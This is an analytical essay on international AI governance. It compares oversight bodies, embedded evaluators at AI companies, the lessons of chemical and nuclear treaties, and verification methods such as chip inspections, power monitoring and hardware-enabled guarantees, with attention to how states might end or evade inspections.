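The General Assembly created a United Nations scientific panel on AI in 2025. The Assembly, where no state has a veto, appoints the panel's members to three-year terms and can change its mandate. But the panel assesses existing research and has no power to inspect anything or decide whether a state has kept an agreement, so governments have less reason to fight over its renewal than over that of a body that could accuse them.

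Britain wants to go further during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four principles. The principles are that people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should serve the public good. The announcement does not name an oversight body, a voting rule or an end date, or say whether the experts could enter a company or country that refused them.

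Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated domestic AI law, which leaves it with less to fall back on if the talks fail. The G20 works by consensus, and both the United States and China are members. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable as obstacles. Its headline uses the phrase "coalition of the willing". A smaller group could agree more easily, but if it left out the United States or China, it would have the same weakness as the team that eleven states formed to monitor North Korea.

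### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give such access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

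*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic and that the company cannot veto what they publish. But Anthropic kept a right to remove information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes this as a right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but the terms of METR's first assessment under the arrangement were broader.

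METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and have a rough idea of how much of the evidence they cannot check.

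METR still disagreed with its host under terms like these. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company with a veto over findings might well have blocked the second finding.

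Anthropic has more control over access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the October announcement that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thought METR was too small and too close to the industry, quoting METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is more serious, because METR is in Anthropic's offices at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank cannot remove its government supervisor.

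Ending the invitation would hurt Anthropic, since it has promised this kind of access and METR could tell the public. The company has also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. But as Anthropic describes it, the pledge does not commit a company to any particular evaluator, so a developer could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one and still claim to be keeping the pledge.

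OpenAI made similar agreements with four organisations, including METR, in November 2026. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Body | Who renews it | Who can block findings | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Body in the draft AI treaty | Needs no renewal, but the United States and China must agree on its budget | Either country can block a finding of violation | Either can refuse a challenge inspection or leave the treaty |
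| European Commission | Needs no renewal; only a new EU law can remove its powers | No company or single government; courts can overturn decisions | A company can refuse, but risks a fine |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, without a veto | No single state | It has no inspection rights |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic can redact evidence but cannot veto publication | Anthropic |
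| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI and each evaluator | OpenAI can redact and request delays | OpenAI |

Of these arrangements, only the draft treaty would give inspectors a way into a rival government's undeclared data centre, and that government could refuse them if it sat on the Council. Adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for challenge inspections would remove this weakness without taking away either country's veto over new limits. The treaty would also need a rule that continues the old budget and keeps the Director-General in office until the two countries agree on a successor.

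## How far does the Syrian case carry over to AI?

Writers on AI governance have drawn different lessons from the OPCW and the Security Council veto. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the OPCW as a model for controlling AI hardware, because chemical plants, like data centres, have both harmless and dangerous uses. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), partly blame Russia's vetoes for the lack of accountability in Syria and warn that relying on outside bodies for enforcement can lead to political deadlock. Sahoo and colleagues note that states with a veto can shield themselves or their allies from sanctions over nuclear violations, and want AI institutions to prevent powerful states from doing the same.

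These warnings mostly concern punishment. The history of the Joint Investigative Mechanism suggests that a rival might also end the investigation itself. The following argument is an inference from that history, not a claim by these authors:

1. A shared AI oversight body needs the consent of rival powers to continue.
2. Sooner or later its findings will hurt one of them.
3. That power will then withdraw its consent, and the oversight will stop.

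### Would the body need its rivals' consent?

An AI treaty would probably include vetoes, because great powers are unlikely to join on other terms. In a research note on the UN Charter written with advanced AI in mind, van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude that the veto was close to inevitable, since both Stalin and the US Congress insisted on one. A year after the Charter, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. The plan required intrusive inspections and would have bypassed any Soviet veto, according to the blog post *you need to know about the baruch plan*. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). A country that was behind in AI could make the same objection to a treaty without vetoes.

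Some proposals would also add an end date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends limiting training computation for five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke wants the parties to decide because the organisation might set conditions that are too lax or too strict, and suggests that the consent of only some parties might be enough.

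Without that variation, one unwilling party could end the agreement by refusing to extend it, much as Russia ended the Mechanism. The consequences would be worse than in 2017, because the ban on chemical weapons stayed in force after the Mechanism closed, whereas Finke's limits on AI would expire with the agreement. Finke also recognises that developers who expected no renewal could spend the last months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists would have a date to work towards.

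The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date, but its inspectors would still need access to data centres in the states they were checking. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shows that a state can withdraw such access long before a treaty expires, and over a dispute unrelated to the inspectors' findings. Russia stopped on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, about three years before the treaty was due to end. Wasil and colleagues report that President Putin's main reason was Western support for Ukraine.

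### Would its findings hurt one of them?

In Syria, the Fact-Finding Mission could confirm a sarin attack without naming the attacker. AI inspectors would often be unable to confirm a violation without also revealing who was responsible. If they found a forbidden training run in a Chinese data centre, for example, they would already know which company ran the building and which government was responsible for it. Confirming the violation would therefore cause the political damage that only attribution caused in Syria.

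Hidden chips leave more room for denial. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. The paper concludes that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that a government could make some of its chips "go missing" and plausibly deny knowing where they went. An AI body would then need investigators who could work out who was using the missing chips.

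Inspectors could also accuse an innocent state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reported that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other heavy computing for AI training. Researchers have since begun to work on the problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) sets up a statistical test of whether a data centre has secretly replaced its declared work with training, based on the rhythm of its power draw, which repeats roughly once a second during a training run. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses current measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. Even so, an accused government could dispute results from such new methods more easily than Syria could dispute the chemistry of its own sarin.

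A hostile government would have less to dispute in a treaty that limited the amount of computation than in one that limited an AI model's dangerous abilities. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

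### Would that state end the inspections?

The comparison with Syria is weakest on what a government would lose by ending inspections. Russia was protecting an ally and lost little when the Mechanism closed. Under a shared AI inspection body, the United States and China would each be inspected, but each would also learn what the other was doing. A government that shut the body down would lose that information.

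Its rival could also retaliate in kind. Aarne and Petrie expect that if one state stopped providing proof of compliance, others would probably stop verifying and complying too, leaving everyone in more danger. Western governments had no similar threat over Syria, since they were not going to respond to a Russian veto by making chemical weapons.

Aarne and Petrie model two powers that can keep an agreement or race to develop AI. They find that even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement, as long as winning is worth only moderately more than the existing balance of power and defecting first gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning.

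A simplified calculation with invented values shows how much a state's choice between an agreement and a race depends on its chance of winning. In this example, the agreement is worth 1 to the state, winning the race 1.5, losing it 0 and a catastrophe −1, and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

- If defecting first gives a 75 per cent chance of winning whenever catastrophe is avoided, a race is worth about 0.91 (0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1). The state keeps the agreement.
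- If the chance of winning is 90 per cent, a race is worth about 1.12, and the state defects.
- If the state thinks there is no risk of catastrophe, a race is worth about 1.13 even with a 75 per cent chance of winning, and it defects.

Mutual inspection therefore protects the shared body best while both governments are honest and afraid of the technology. It does much less to restrain a government that is already cheating, because that government has decided the race is worth the risk. It also needs to keep inspectors away from the evidence, so the body would be most likely to lose access when it had something important to find.

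Retaliation also does not always restore inspections. When Russia stopped the New START inspections, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, but Russia did not let the Americans back in. Both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits, although neither could now check on site. The treaty expired in 2026. The United States or China might likewise hesitate to abandon an AI treaty over one refused inspection, and the other could exploit that hesitation by refusing one inspection at a time.

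*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that the other parties could presume the refusing state had something to hide, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation. This would be only a partial remedy, because somebody would still have to impose the consequences.

The great powers might also refuse to accept any restraint on AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Assad had barrel bombs and, from 2015, Russian aircraft to use instead of chemical weapons. A government that believed AI would decide the balance of power would have no such alternative, so it would have more reason to end inspections that hindered it.

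### Why a gap in AI oversight could do more damage

Syria's sarin did not become more powerful in the nineteen months between the Mechanism's closure and the start of the new team's work. Finke estimates that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. In a nineteen-month gap, the country that was behind could build a new data centre and perhaps take the lead.

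Better training methods would add to the effect of new buildings. If methods kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run after nineteen months would achieve as much as one nearly six times its size would have at the start. Inspectors who returned then might find models far more capable than any they had seen before, even if nobody had bought another chip.

Investigators of an AI company might also find that the evidence was gone. In Syria, investigators could still examine a chlorine cylinder years after an attack and compare sarin with stored samples from the government's stockpile. A company can delete its training logs in moments. It could also move a one-terabyte model elsewhere in about 80 seconds over a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection, a typical size for a data centre, running at full speed.

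Some verification designs would leave the evidence with the state under inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes short digital fingerprints (hashes) of the data entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, which protects trade secrets, and the operator stores the data for as long as the agreement requires. The verifier can later demand some of the data and have a secure facility check it against the fingerprints. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

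The operator's duty to store the data would end with the agreement. The verifier would still have the fingerprints but could not reconstruct the data from them. A treaty could reduce the risk of losing the data by requiring the operator to deposit encrypted copies with a neutral state, under an obligation that outlasted the inspectors' mandate. Governments would worry about theft, but without such copies a later investigator could do little with the fingerprints.

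Finally, AI has no organisation ready to take over. When the Mechanism closed, the OPCW already had a treaty, inspectors, designated laboratories and a voting rule without a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency played a similar role for Iran, where its inspections continued after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Security Council meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and April 2025, and the Council did not vote at any of them. Willing governments could form a team like the one that replaced the North Korea panel, but it would have no right to enter a data centre.

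### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six methods for checking how states use AI chips, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. They cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Any one method, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, and using several would guard against the failure of one. The column on a lapse is an inference from how each method works, not their finding.

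| Layer | What it does | If the body's mandate lapses | What is still undeveloped or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what the chips compute | Chips may keep recording, but outsiders lose the right to see the records | Designs that a hostile government cannot defeat |
| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips | The owner can disconnect them | Suitable taps, analysis methods and trusted computers |
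| Analog sensors | Measure power use and other physical signs of activity | The owner can remove them | Sensors, sealed server cases and reliable models of normal use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Staff can still contact a foreign government, but without the programme's protection | Little technology needed; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews | Question staff about their work | The host can refuse them | Little technology needed; staff may lie successfully |
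| National intelligence | Uses spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Continues without consent | Outsiders find it hard to check |

Only national intelligence would clearly continue at full strength. Sahoo and colleagues note that the discovery of Iraq's covert nuclear programme in 1991, and of Iran's later, depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. But intelligence can also fail for years. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1973, with more than 50,000 staff, and Western governments learned its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, who might have found it sooner.

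Satellites would help mainly with large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, and 1,000 could do so in about eleven days. A state could therefore break the limit repeatedly in a building too small for satellites to detect reliably.

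Even at a large and well-known data centre, outside surveillance would not show whether AI was being trained. After a lapse, foreign agencies would still know where the building was and roughly how much power it used. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. To find out, the agencies would need a source inside or access to the chips.

### Inspecting data centres

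Governments could start physical inspection sooner than any other method. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could immediately begin visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras. They think more physical access could often make up for missing technology. Ansari also rates inspection as ready for use, though it needs many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that export controls would be a good place to test inspections and other checks before a wider treaty depends on them.

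Inspectors could be quite effective while they are present. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that cameras, power meters, reruns of declared work and other checks could together prevent violations inside monitored sites. If doubts remained, the operator could cut power to all the chips in a building from one point.

Almost all of this depends on the host's permission. If the mandate lapsed, the inspectors would keep their records and chip counts but could not see whether anyone moved the chips the next day. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers some protection because it supports separate American and Chinese verification efforts as well as the shared technical body. A national team with its own right of access under the treaty could stay if the shared body ran out of money or lost its director. But the host government could still expel that team, as Russia's treatment of American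 nuclear inspectors shows.

### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would have hardware do part of the inspector's job. A secure processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would monitor the chip's instructions and data. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two ways of using flexHEGs.

Under a verification-based agreement, the processor would help each state prove what its chips had done but would not restrict what the chips could do. If the agreement broke down, a government could stop supplying the proofs. Its rivals would notice at once and could respond.

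Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chip itself would block forbidden work, such as training a model above a set size without safety checks. Any change to the rules would need signatures from all or most participating states, so no single government could rewrite them. The rules could remain in force even if the oversight body closed, a major advantage over the Mechanism, whose work stopped as soon as its mandate ended.

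The protection would weaken over time. Aarne and Petrie expect that inspectors would still have to look for tampering, and a country able to make its own chips could gradually replace the restricted ones. They also fear that one state could secretly learn how to defeat the restrictions while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. Mainly for this reason, they think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, although less protection would remain after it lapsed.

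Under the proposed design for updating the rules, a disagreement between the parties could shut down chips. Each version of the rules would expire after a period such as three months, to make users install the latest one, and a chip without a valid version would lock. A state that had learned to bypass the locks on its own chips could therefore disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the next version.

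Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that some fraction of the participating states, such as a majority, should be able to extend the existing version. This would work poorly if the United States and China were the only two signatories, because a majority would require both, and either could lock all the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, neither could cause a shutdown, but either could keep extending an outdated version and perhaps go on using it in secret. With three signatories under majority rule, two could threaten to lock the chips unless the third gave in. A complete shutdown could be avoided if chips reverted to a more restrictive set of basic rules when a version expired, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

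The chips are not ready either. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still classed such guarantees as technology that needed research, and rated as speculative a system that required several governments to approve each training run. For chips that measure their own computation, Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use would take another four. On that estimate, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.
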